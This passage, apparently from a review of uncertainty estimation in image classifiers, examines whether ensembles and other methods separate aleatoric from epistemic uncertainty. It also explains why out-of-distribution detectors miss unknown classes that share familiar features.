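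The method that produces the members can also affect how the uncertainty is divided between the two estimates. Wimmer and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons, an unknown class. One classifier was a deep ensemble. The other used a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws the members from a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. Both became more uncertain about the polygons, as they should, but the ensemble raised both estimates while the Laplace members raised almost only the epistemic one. The Laplace members also attributed most of the uncertainty about nearly square rectangles, which are ambiguous known inputs, to the epistemic part, whereas the ensemble behaved roughly as expected. A high epistemic estimate on its own therefore does not identify an unknown class.

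### Correlated estimates

If the two estimates measured different things, many images should score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* tested this for twelve methods that output a distribution over class probabilities, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. For each method, it ranked the test images by each estimate and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods, and de Jong and colleagues cite 0.88 as the lower limit for that dataset.

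The two estimates may be correlated because ordinary test images contain too little epistemic uncertainty for them to diverge. The benchmark therefore repeated the test on images with artificial corruptions, such as blur and compression artefacts, at the two mildest of five levels. On ImageNet the correlations fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the correlation rose for the method whose estimates had been least correlated. The corrupted images still show known classes, so the test covers unfamiliar conditions but not unknown objects.

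The aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at separating corrupted ImageNet pictures from clean ones, which is a task meant for epistemic estimates. The epistemic estimates also predicted rather well how much human annotators disagreed about the label of a clean picture, which aleatoric estimates are supposed to measure.

De Jong and colleagues reply that correlated estimates do not indicate failure if the true quantities are correlated. If each estimate is proportional to the true uncertainty plus random error, and the network has learned least about the ambiguous images, two valid estimates will be correlated. According to the benchmark itself, ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet, which should make them harder to learn.

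The benchmark gives some indication of how much correlation is unavoidable. Using a related decomposition, it compared each method's epistemic estimates with the annotators' disagreement, a stand-in for the true aleatoric uncertainty. The correlations were at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below those between the two estimates. These figures may be too low, because annotators' votes are noisy and noise weakens a correlation. But the same reasoning counts against the reply. Independent errors in the two estimates should make them less correlated than the true quantities, so a correlation of 0.99 would require true uncertainties that rank images in almost the same order. It seems more likely that the estimates share errors, which would mean that they are not properly separated.

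The benchmark also included a pair of estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric one was the output of an ordinary network. The epistemic one, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an input's features lie from the mean features of the known classes in several layers. Its values were unrelated to the annotators' disagreement. It was the best at detecting corrupted pictures, but its layer weights had been fitted on pictures with the same level of corruption. Ensembles did better than it at the next level of corruption.

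Taking the two estimates from different parts of the network does not guarantee success either. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty separated clothes from digits almost perfectly, but it had the lowest AUROC of all methods on the corrupted ImageNet pictures, 0.675. The corrupted pictures still show known classes, so this result does not contradict the one with clothes, but it shows how much the quality of an epistemic estimate depends on the test.

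### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues changed the two kinds of uncertainty separately and observed how the estimates responded, because correlations across images cannot show which kind an estimate follows. They require each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and to ignore the other kind, which they call orthogonality. Consistency alone is not enough, because a method that output the total uncertainty twice would satisfy it, even though both copies would rise with either kind.

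In one experiment, the classifiers were trained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. More data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one unchanged. In the other, the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples were shuffled, in steps of 10%. This should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one roughly unchanged, since the inputs stay the same. The true uncertainties cannot be observed, so the classifier's error rate is used as a proxy for whichever kind of uncertainty the experiment changes.

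They combine the results into one number, the uncertainty disentanglement error:

¼ ( |ρ(*a*, *A*) − 1| + |ρ(*e*, *E*) − 1| + |ρ(*a*, *E*)| + |ρ(*e*, *A*)| ).

Here *a* and *e* are the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates, *A* is the error rate in the label-noise experiment, *E* is the error rate in the training-set experiment, and ρ is the ordinary linear correlation. Perfect separation gives an error of 0. A method that outputs the total uncertainty twice would have four correlations of 1 and an error of 0.5. Two estimates that are uncorrelated with both error rates would also have an error of 0.5.

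The test covered two image collections (CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST), chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings. For deep ensembles, the correlations averaged over these four datasets were as follows, with absolute values where the ideal is 0:

| What changed | Estimate | Ideal correlation with the error rate | Entropy split | Predicted variance of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set size | Epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
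| Training-set size | Aleatoric | 0 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Label noise | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Label noise | Epistemic | 0 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

In both experiments, each estimate from the entropy split changes with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, but also with the other kind. With predicted variances, label noise raises the epistemic estimate almost as reliably as the aleatoric one. De Jong and colleagues ran the same test on dropout and two related methods that randomise individual weights. Averaged over the datasets, the disentanglement error was between 0.36 and 0.46 for the entropy split and between 0.51 and 0.73 for predicted variances. The entropy split was therefore only moderately better than no separation, and predicted variances were worse.

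Correlation is an imperfect measure because it ignores the size of a change. An aleatoric estimate that drifts steadily from 0.100 to 0.101 counts as badly as one that doubles. It is also unclear whether the true epistemic uncertainty stays constant under label noise. With 100 labels for one kind of input, the standard error of an estimated probability is about 0.01 if the true value is 0.99, but 0.05 if it is 0.5. So noise makes the probabilities harder to learn, and Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat in their experiments with noisy data. Some of the apparent failure in the last row of the table may therefore be correct behaviour.

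The aleatoric estimate's failure to stay constant as the training set grows is harder to explain away, but studies disagree on whether it rises or falls. It rose in most of de Jong and colleagues' tests and fell in three of Wimmer and colleagues' four. It also fell for most methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, for example, it fell from 0.235 with a tenth of the data to 0.084 with all of it.

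The length of training may be part of the reason. De Jong and colleagues gave small training sets proportionally more passes, so that every network received about the same number of updates. Training a network very often on the same few pictures tends to make it overconfident, which lowers its entropy. When they kept the number of passes fixed in a toy problem, the networks trained on few points underfitted and predicted more aleatoric uncertainty. If this explanation is right, the aleatoric estimate partly measures how long the network has trained.

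#### The ImageNet ensemble

De Jong and colleagues obtained their most favourable result on ImageNet, where they trained three networks from random starting weights with four training-set sizes and four levels of label noise. With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate met both requirements. Its correlation with the error rate differed from the ideal by 0.026 when the training-set size changed and by 0.015 when the label noise changed. The aleatoric estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, differing from the ideal by 0.001, but it also had an unwanted correlation of 0.947 with the error rate when the training-set size changed. That correlation accounted for nearly all of the disentanglement error of 0.248.

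The high correlations across ImageNet images therefore do not prove that the epistemic estimate is useless, but the evidence in its favour is weak. Each correlation uses only four points from a single run, and four points that rise and then fall by the same amount also have a correlation of zero. The test also uses averages over the whole test set. As de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, good average behaviour does not guarantee that the split is right for an individual image, which is what a detector needs.

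### Leaving out one class at a time

De Jong and colleagues also tested the estimates on unknown classes. They left one class out of the training data, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on pictures from all classes. They then used each estimate as an OOD score and computed how well it separated the missing class from the known ones. They repeated this for every class. The missing class is often similar to the known ones. When cats are left out of CIFAR-10, for example, dogs and horses remain.

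The epistemic estimate should have a high AUROC in this test. De Jong and colleagues expected the aleatoric estimate to stay near 0.5, since a network has no basis for estimating the ambiguity of a class it has never seen. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the aleatoric estimate, followed by that of the epistemic estimate.

| Split and data | Dropout | DropConnect | Flipout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
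| Entropy, CIFAR-10 | 0.651 / 0.649 | 0.657 / 0.658 | 0.625 / 0.579 | 0.689 / 0.701 |
| Entropy, Fashion-MNIST | 0.761 / 0.764 | 0.766 / 0.746 | 0.661 / 0.579 | 0.780 / 0.787 |
| Entropy, wine | 0.943 / 0.670 | 0.954 / 0.883 | 0.982 / 0.974 | 0.981 / 0.952 |
| Entropy, brain recordings | 0.512 / 0.511 | 0.517 / 0.510 | 0.510 / 0.505 | 0.523 / 0.522 |
| Variance, CIFAR-10 | 0.644 / 0.642 | 0.650 / 0.657 | 0.626 / 0.629 | 0.679 / 0.709 |
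| Variance, Fashion-MNIST | 0.753 / 0.769 | 0.748 / 0.780 | 0.649 / 0.673 | 0.768 / 0.811 |
| Variance, wine | 0.971 / 0.961 | 0.959 / 0.957 | 0.981 / 0.981 | 0.985 / 0.984 |
| Variance, brain recordings | 0.517 / 0.512 | 0.510 / 0.509 | 0.512 / 0.514 | 0.514 / 0.516 |

(DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units. Flipout adds random noise to the weights.)

With the entropy split, the aleatoric estimate was better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the epistemic estimate was better in the other four by at most 0.012. With predicted variances, the epistemic estimate was better in nine comparisons, worse in six and equal in one, and its largest advantage was 0.043. The two estimates from predicted variances were bound to be similar because both are entropies computed around the same mean scores. Neither estimate detected much on the brain recordings, so those comparisons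 are weak evidence.

An aleatoric estimate can detect an unknown class. Suppose the network has learned dogs and horses, and a picture of a cat gives it some evidence for each. One ensemble member predicts (0.60, 0.40) and another (0.55, 0.45). Because both are unsure in nearly the same way, the aleatoric part is 0.98 bits and the epistemic part only 0.002. A threshold on the aleatoric estimate would flag the cat as unknown, while a threshold on the epistemic estimate would probably miss it.

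A high aleatoric estimate therefore does not prove that a picture is ambiguous. The experiment shows that the aleatoric *estimate* responds to missing knowledge. The uncertainty about the missing class is still mostly epistemic, because removing cats from the training set did not make the photographs of cats any less clear, and adding labelled cats would resolve most of the uncertainty.

The experiment reveals little about the unknown inputs that escape detection. On CIFAR-10, the best AUROC was 0.709, so in about 29% of pairs of one known and one unknown picture, the known picture had the higher uncertainty score. These failures could come from unknown pictures with confident predictions or from known pictures with very uncertain ones, and the AUROC does not show which.

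De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network maps known and unknown inputs to the same region of its hidden representation. They infer this from the good performance of the aleatoric estimate across all methods and did not measure the features. However, if the unknown class had exactly the same features as typical known pictures, both AUROCs would be close to 0.5. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 fit better with an unknown class whose pictures the network often maps between known classes, where its predictions are uncertain, and only sometimes to the middle of one.

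### Scoring unknown inputs by epistemic uncertainty

An OOD score can be useful even if the method behind it does not cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared the epistemic scores of many methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 network for each. They tested near-OOD inputs (from the SSB-hard and NINCO collections) separately from far-OOD inputs (plant photographs from iNaturalist and a collection of textures). On the far-OOD inputs, deep ensembles and a credal method called CreRL had clearly higher average AUROCs than a single ordinary network. The best methods included some that use distributions over class probabilities and some that use credal sets, so neither kind was consistently better.

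That ranking is not evidence about SSB-hard and NINCO, where the unknown classes resemble known ones. It also shows only that the epistemic scores are useful. The experiment with left-out classes is a reason to check how the same methods' aleatoric estimates perform before crediting the result to separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

In active learning with the blended digits, selecting examples by epistemic uncertainty worked much better than selecting them by entropy. Hofman and colleagues could not confirm this advantage on more ordinary data. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and consistently better on two collections of tabular data. The results probably differ because almost all the digits in the pool were ambiguous, while few CIFAR-10 pictures are. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can help only if there are ambiguous inputs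 to filter out.

#### Why evidential networks do poorly

Hofman and colleagues see the poor far-OOD results of evidential and posterior networks as support for earlier doubts that such networks represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The way these networks are trained gives some reason for the doubts. The training labels contain the correct class but not the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to derive that amount from the form of the loss, which includes a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* used the original maximum penalty strength of 1 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet this prevented the network from learning, and only a value of 0.001 worked well. The uncertainty a network reports may thus depend on a setting that researchers choose and that is unrelated to its actual epistemic uncertainty.

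The two estimates of an evidential network are also closely related. If there are two classes and all the evidence is for one of them, the amount of evidence determines both parts of the entropy split, and both are small when there is a lot of evidence. In the benchmark's tests on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two estimates reached 0.9993.

On ImageNet, evidential networks were considerably better than other methods in the same benchmark at detecting their own wrong predictions. But they also made more wrong predictions, and the advantage disappeared among networks of similar accuracy. Detecting a mistake on a known class is also a different task from recognising an input from an unknown class.

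### When the members agree too much

Ensemble disagreement should fall as the training set grows, and in the benchmark's deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, the average fell from 0.161 with a tenth of the training data to 0.037 with all of it. However, members can also agree for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

One such reason is a shared starting point. De Jong and colleagues made three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained each further on CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed much less than the members of an ensemble trained from random weights. They also failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Both unwanted correlations were at least 0.9, and the disentanglement error rose from 0.332 to 0.545. The copies probably kept many of the same features, so their predictions differed little.

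This may account for some of the high correlations that *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found on ImageNet, because it also started from pretrained networks there. It cannot account for the equally high correlations on CIFAR-10, where de Jong and colleagues note that the networks were trained from scratch.

Sharing layers has an even stronger effect on disagreement. A shallow ensemble is one network with several output layers, so all its members use the same features. When trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, it had an average disagreement of 0.001, compared with 0.161 for the deep ensemble. Both were trained on the same number of images, so the gap can hardly reflect a difference in how much they had learned. The absolute size of a disagreement therefore means little unless we know how the members were made.

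Larger networks may also disagree less, even if they are trained separately. We can think of a large network as the average of many smaller ones inside it. Suppose that for some unknown input, a small network predicts either (0.99, 0.01) or (0.01, 0.99), with equal probability. An ensemble of many such networks has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, of which 0.92 bits are epistemic. Now suppose that each member is a large network that averages 100 of the small ones. Most members will predict probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The total is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part is only about 0.007 bits. The small networks disagree as much as before, but their disagreement is now inside each member, so the formula counts it as aleatoric.

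Real networks need not behave like such averages. When Wimmer and colleagues gave each member of an ensemble more capacity, the aleatoric estimate fell considerably, although it should have risen under the averaging argument. Larger members may fit the training data more closely and become more confident. If the members average out their conflicts on an unknown input, they disagree little but their total entropy stays high, so a threshold on total entropy can still detect the input. If they all become confident of the same wrong class, neither total entropy nor disagreement will reveal it.

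## Why unknown inputs with familiar features are missed, and when they are caught

Training encourages a network to keep the properties that separate the known classes, but not other properties. Separately trained networks can therefore all confidently assign an unknown object to the same wrong class when it shares the kept properties of that class. If the object shares properties with several known classes instead, the prediction is often uncertain, and a detector can catch it.

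### Training as a filter

Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter. Its early layers respond to generic patterns, and its later layers respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes. The softmax layer can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so training favours features that group each class into its own compact cluster. The network probably filters out information that does not help with this. A network trained to tell cats from trucks and airplanes needs features such as fur, ears, wheels or wings. It does not need snout length, which would help separate cats from dogs, because its training data contain no dogs.

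The same filter explains why softmax confidence detects unknown inputs as well as it does. A convolutional unit gives its largest output when its input matches the pattern of its weights. An unrelated picture matches few of the patterns that matter for the known classes, so its features tend to be weak. The patterns it does match rarely occur in a combination typical of a known class. Pearce and colleagues found both effects in a small network with 64 features and in larger networks trained on standard image collections.

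They also tested the filter on a much wider range of inputs than benchmarks usually contain. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but all contained traces of digits, so high confidence required some resemblance to a known class, but not an actual digit.

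#### Strength and direction

We can write the score of class *i* as

*w*ᵢ·*z* = ‖*w*ᵢ‖ · ‖*z*‖ · cos *θ*ᵢ,

where ‖*w*ᵢ‖ is the length of the weight vector, ‖*z*‖ is the length of the feature vector, and *θ*ᵢ is the angle between them. The length ‖*z*‖ measures how strong the features are. The cosine measures how well their combination matches the one that counts towards class *i*, with 1 for a perfect match.

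Weaker features always lower the softmax confidence, because all scores move towards zero and the probabilities towards an even split. A lower best cosine also lowers the confidence for some arrangements of the weight vectors, but may not for others. In trained networks, Pearce and colleagues found weight vectors of similar length that pointed in roughly evenly spread directions. With *K* classes, an even spread means that any two weight vectors have a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1), which for three classes is −0.5, or an angle of 120 degrees. Pearce and colleagues prove that with this arrangement a lower best cosine lowers the confidence for two, three or very many classes.

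To get a formula that is easy to read, they assume a perfectly even spread, and they assume that the features have a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1) with every class except the best match. If the weight vectors have length 1, the softmax confidence is then

1 / (1 + (*K* − 1) · exp(−‖*z*‖ (1/(*K* − 1) + max cos *θ*))).

For ten classes, this gives:

| Length of the features | Largest cosine | Softmax confidence |
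|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

If known pictures typically have the values in the top row, a detector can catch unknown pictures like those in the other three rows. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an unknown picture with a confidence of 0.98 still ranks below a known one with 0.9996. However, an unknown picture with a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 gets the same confidence as a known one.

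The formula is a rough model. When the weight vectors are evenly spread, the ten cosines must sum to zero, so the assumption about the other nine classes is exact only if the largest cosine is 1. In the bottom row, the confidence is 0.51 instead of 0.56 if the other nine cosines are equal.

An experiment by Pearce and colleagues supports the claim that the arrangement of the weight vectors matters. They fixed the weight vectors of a small network in several arrangements, trained the remaining layers on three classes of digits, and used pictures of clothes as unknown inputs. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but the AUROC was high only when the weight vectors were evenly spread or the network could learn them freely.

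This account also makes it seem less likely that an unknown input will get an extreme feature value and therefore an extreme confidence, as the jacket did in the density example with handwritten digits. Pearce and colleagues argue that such examples come from diagrams with one or two dimensions, where the obvious way to make an unusual input is to multiply a normal one by a large number. Pixel values have fixed limits, and unfamiliar pictures mostly produce weaker features, so these pictures should seldom end up beyond the known classes. Pictures that end up among the known classes are then the greater worry, and Pearce and colleagues' measurements on standard benchmarks support this.

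### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on class scores succeed mainly because unknown pictures lack familiar features, not because the detectors respond to anything new in them. They study a detector that rejects a picture if its largest class score (the maximum logit) is low.

Suppose we show a teapot to the network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes. The teapot has no fur, wheels or wings, so all three scores are low and the detector rejects it, even if the network has no feature for spouts. But a dog has fur, ears and four legs, which raise the "cat" score, and the network has no feature for a long snout that could lower it.

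The largest score contains some information that the softmax function removes. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 3, −2 and −3. A detector that uses the largest score can tell these two cases apart.

#### Which features are missing

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and counted the active features. On average, about 10 features exceeded a value of 1 for pictures from the known classes, but only about 6 for pictures from the unknown ones. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the known classes formed six clusters away from the centre, and most of the unknown pictures lay in the middle.

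The missing activity could come from the object or from its background. To find out which, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from the PASCAL collection, in which annotators had outlined every object. Eight classes were known, including dogs, birds and trains, and seven were unknown, including cats, buses and cars. The researchers blurred the object in each picture of a known class, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. A feature that changes must depend at least partly on the object.

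They then calculated how much each group of features lowered the best class score of an unknown picture, compared with an average known picture of the same predicted class. For the unknown picture with the lowest score, the results were:

| Effect of blurring the object on the feature | Effect of the feature on the class score | Reduction in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens it | Raises the score | 6.23 |
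| Strengthens it | Lowers the score | 1.11 |
| Weakens it | Lowers the score | 0.13 |
| Strengthens it | Raises the score | 0.05 |

Most of the reduction came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and count in favour of its class. These features accounted for nearly all the variation in the detector's score across the 857 unknown pictures. In the unknown pictures that were hardest to detect, which the detector scored as most familiar, the effect was reversed, and these features contributed more to the class score than they did in an average known picture.

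Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because a low score must come from lower contributions of some kind. The experiment also shows that the contributions come mainly from the object and that unfamiliar content hardly lowers the score directly. Blurring leaves the object's outline visible, so the experiment may miss features that respond only to shape.

#### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. They expected the largest class score to outperform the distance-based Mahalanobis method. The Mahalanobis method weights features by how much they vary, whereas a class score gives weight to the features that matter for that class. The table shows the AUROC of both methods and of softmax confidence.

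| Collection | Known / unknown classes | Largest class score | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier unknown classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder unknown classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

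The prediction was correct by a wide margin, but this is not evidence against every method that uses distance or density. The feature density in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did well on clothes and digits, though that test used far-OOD inputs. It also uses a separate covariance for each class, while the Mahalanobis method uses one covariance for all classes.

They also predicted that a detector would mistake partly hidden known objects for unknown ones. The AUROC was 0.67 when they compared clear known objects with clear unknown objects, and fell to 0.54, close to chance, when they blurred the known objects. This agrees with the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, since a detector that responded to unusual content would probably also give blurred objects a high OOD score.

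The third prediction was that training on additional classes would improve detection by giving the network more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, then compared training with and without the remaining 80 classes. Adding the 80 classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the detector still used only the scores of the ten known classes. Many features also became more specialised. Without the extra classes, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known pictures, but with them, five features were active on 2% or fewer.

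This test is the most informative of the three because only the features changed, while the scoring rule stayed the same. It does not isolate the cause of the improvement, since the extra classes also added far more training pictures, and some of them may resemble the unknown classes. After the additional training, unknown pictures still activated fewer features than known ones, so detection still seemed to depend on the absence of familiar features.

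If the hypothesis is right, a familiar object can cause a classifier to miss an unfamiliar one in the same picture. For example, a photograph of a cat next to an unknown machine could get a high "cat" score from the cat alone. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also expected that small deliberate changes to a picture could easily raise its largest score. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues later confirmed this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

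### An example with two features

A classifier can completely miss an unknown class that is easy to recognise, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two features describe every object. The fur feature runs from bare metal to thick fur, and the snout feature measures how far the front sticks out. The known classes, flat-fronted trucks centred at (−2, 0) and cats centred at (2, 0), are equally common. Dogs, an unknown class, are centred at (2, 3). Within each class, the two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

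The best classifier for the known classes gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4 × fur)). The snout does not appear in this formula because it has the same distribution for cats and trucks. The probability of "cat" is 0.9997 at the centre of the dogs, the same as at the centre of the cats.

Softmax confidence depends only on how far the fur value is from zero. This distance has the same distribution for trucks, cats and dogs, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. When the detector accepts 95% of the known inputs, it also accepts 95% of the dogs. The classifier is the best possible for its task, so poor training did not cause the failure.

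The snout feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.98 if the detector treated longer snouts as a sign of an unknown object. If it only measured how far the snout value is from zero in either direction, the AUROC would still be 0.97.

If both features reach the last hidden layer, a density estimate can use the snout even though the softmax output does not depend on it. If an earlier layer drops the snout, dogs and cats have identical features even though their inputs differ, which is feature overlap, and no detector that sees only those features can separate them.

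#### A smaller difference

Now suppose the unknown class is a flat-faced breed of dog centred at (2, 0.5). Softmax confidence again has an AUROC of 0.5, but the snout helps much less. Even a detector built from the exact distributions of both classes reaches an AUROC of at most 0.64 against the cats. A detector that measures how far the snout value is from zero, in either direction, reaches 0.54.

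About 80% of the cats' distribution now overlaps with the dogs'. If the two features contain all the information the input carries about the object, a better network cannot remove this limit. This is input overlap, because many known and unknown inputs are themselves indistinguishable. Softmax confidence is equally useless for both breeds, so we cannot tell from its AUROC which kind of overlap caused the failure.

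The example also makes the snout feature look more useful than it is in general, because we chose an unknown class whose snout differs from those of the known classes. A detector that used only the snout would miss an unknown class that had an ordinary snout but differed in some other way. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter. Keeping more features makes more unknown classes detectable, but it does not determine in advance which differences a detector should respond to.

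### Why an ensemble may agree

An ensemble may not solve the problem with the dogs at (2, 3), even though the training data contain few objects like them. Suppose each member is trained on its own sample of cats and trucks. In this example, the best estimate of a feature's weight is the difference between the feature's average for cats and its average for trucks. The true difference in snout length is zero, but the estimate will vary slightly from sample to sample.

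| Training examples per member | Typical error in the snout weight | Resulting change in the score at the centre of the dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.045 | 0.13 |

The fur feature contributes 8 in favour of "cat" at this point. With 20 examples, the error in the snout weight would have to be about six times its typical size to reverse the decision, so nearly all members predict "cat" with high confidence. With 2,000 examples, they agree even more closely.

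More data about cats and trucks makes the ensemble members better at telling the two apart. They all correctly learn that the snout is irrelevant to this distinction, but none learns whether an object with fur and a long snout is a cat at all. Ensemble disagreement measures uncertainty about the boundary between known classes, and in this example that uncertainty shrinks even though dogs remain as unfamiliar as before.

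Whether the ensemble members disagree about dogs depends on how much snouts vary among known objects. Snouts vary within both known classes, so the training data provide evidence that the snout weight should be close to zero. If all known objects had the same snout value, the data would provide no evidence about the weight. Each member could then keep its own random starting weight, and the members might disagree. But a common form of regularisation pulls unused weights towards zero, and an earlier layer may have removed the feature.

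Dietterich and Guyer reach a similar conclusion about real networks. They expect only modest gains from modelling epistemic uncertainty on top of features that measure familiarity, and argue that an ensemble would have to learn different features to do much better. Starting from different random weights may provide some of that variety, but it does not change the training task.

#### A test with related species

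Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, tested ensembles on unknown species. They use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a classifier confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one. One classifier learned 745 bird species and another learned 1,501 insect species. The team sorted the unknown species into seven groups by how closely each was related to any known species, ranging from species in the same genus as a known one to plants and fungi.

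They trained all networks from scratch. Networks pretrained on ImageNet might already have learned some of the supposedly unknown animals. The following AUROCs are for ensembles of five networks on the nearest group:

| Score | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class score, averaged over members | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Disagreement between members | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| Distance to the nearest training picture in the features | 64.1% | 72.6% |

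(The disagreement score is closely related to the one from the entropy split, but compares the average prediction with the members' predictions in the reverse direction.)

Single networks reached 68.0% and 75.3% with the largest class score. Averaging this score over five ensemble members improved the results by two to three percentage points, but the members' disagreement did worse than a single network's score. Of the three measures, the largest class score was best for all but the most distant unknown classes, for which disagreement was better. An ensemble can therefore detect unrelated objects well and still add little for the unknown classes that most resemble known ones.

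Unknown species were generally easier to detect the more distant they were from the known classes, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals from unrelated groups. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, so their features are familiar even though no plant is a known class. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the familiarity hypothesis well.

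Networks trained to distinguish bird species detected unknown birds better than networks trained only to distinguish genera, families or orders, even when the unknown birds belonged to a different family or order. This fits the idea of a filter, because a more detailed task favors keeping more properties of each picture. Lang and colleagues instead point to an earlier finding that detection improves with accuracy on the known classes. The two explanations are compatible, because better features could improve both accuracy and detection.

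Training networks to avoid features that reveal an animal's genus, family or order improved detection of the unknown species most closely related to known ones. The AUROC of the ensembles' largest class score rose to 72.7% for birds and 79.5% for insects. The features of unknown birds also moved away from those of their closest known relatives, as expected if shared features cause unknown species to be missed. But the networks became worse at detecting more distant species, so the training did not improve detection of unknown classes in general.

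### Unknown inputs between known classes

Unknown objects can share features with more than one known class. Suppose pushchairs with a fleece cover are a third unknown class in the two-feature example. They have some of the metal of trucks and some of the fur of cats, and are centred at (0, 0). There, the classifier gives each known class a probability of one half, so the entropy is 1 bit.

Softmax confidence now separates the unknown class from the known ones with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.5 for both breeds of dog. Only the position of the unknown class has changed, not the classifier or its training data.

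All members of a well-trained ensemble place the boundary close to a fur value of zero, so they agree about the pushchairs too. The aleatoric estimate detects the unknown input but ensemble disagreement does not, as with the left-out cat between dogs and horses.

#### Five positions for an unknown input

In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) classify unknown inputs by their position relative to the known classes. They argue that a detector built for inputs in one position will often fail on those in another.

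| Type | Position | Kaur and colleagues' name for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far from all known data | Epistemic |
| 2 | Far from each known class, but within the overall spread of the data | Epistemic |
| 3 | Close to the boundary between two classes | Aleatoric |
| 4 | Far from its closest class in a direction in which that class varies a lot | Epistemic |
| 5 | Slightly away from its closest class in a direction in which that class hardly varies | Epistemic |

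The pushchairs are type 3. The long-snouted dogs resemble types 4 and 5 because they differ from cats in a direction that does not separate the known classes. If cats' snouts hardly varied, even a small difference would be informative, so the flat-faced dogs would be much easier to detect.

Kaur and colleagues used two known classes shaped like interlocking half-moons to demonstrate the problem. They placed one cluster of unknown points far from all the data (A), one away from the individual classes but within the overall spread (B), and one near the boundary (C). They set each detector to accept 95% of the known points.

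| What the detector measures | Unknown points caught | Clusters it fails to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data as a whole | 39% | B and C |
| Softmax confidence | 61% | A |
| How poorly the main directions of variation of each class describe the point | 81% | C |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest training points | 15% | A and B |

Together, the four measurements caught 99.55% of the unknown points. The combination also worked well on real pictures, though not always better than its parts. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 85.9% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 72.9% for the Mahalanobis method and 44.7% for softmax confidence. When house numbers were the known classes, the Mahalanobis method alone caught slightly more unknown pictures from two other collections than the combination did.

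They also tested the CIFAR-10 network on pictures of the sea, roads, bees and butterflies, which share features with the known classes of ships, cars and birds. They show one picture with features between those of cats and frogs, and another with features between those of airplanes and cars. The combined detector caught both pictures, but the Mahalanobis method missed them. Because these examples were selected, they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. They are also plotted on a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances.

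Kaur and colleagues use "aleatoric" for type 3 to describe the position of the features. The picture itself may be clear, as in a sharp photograph of a bee.

#### Annotators who cannot agree

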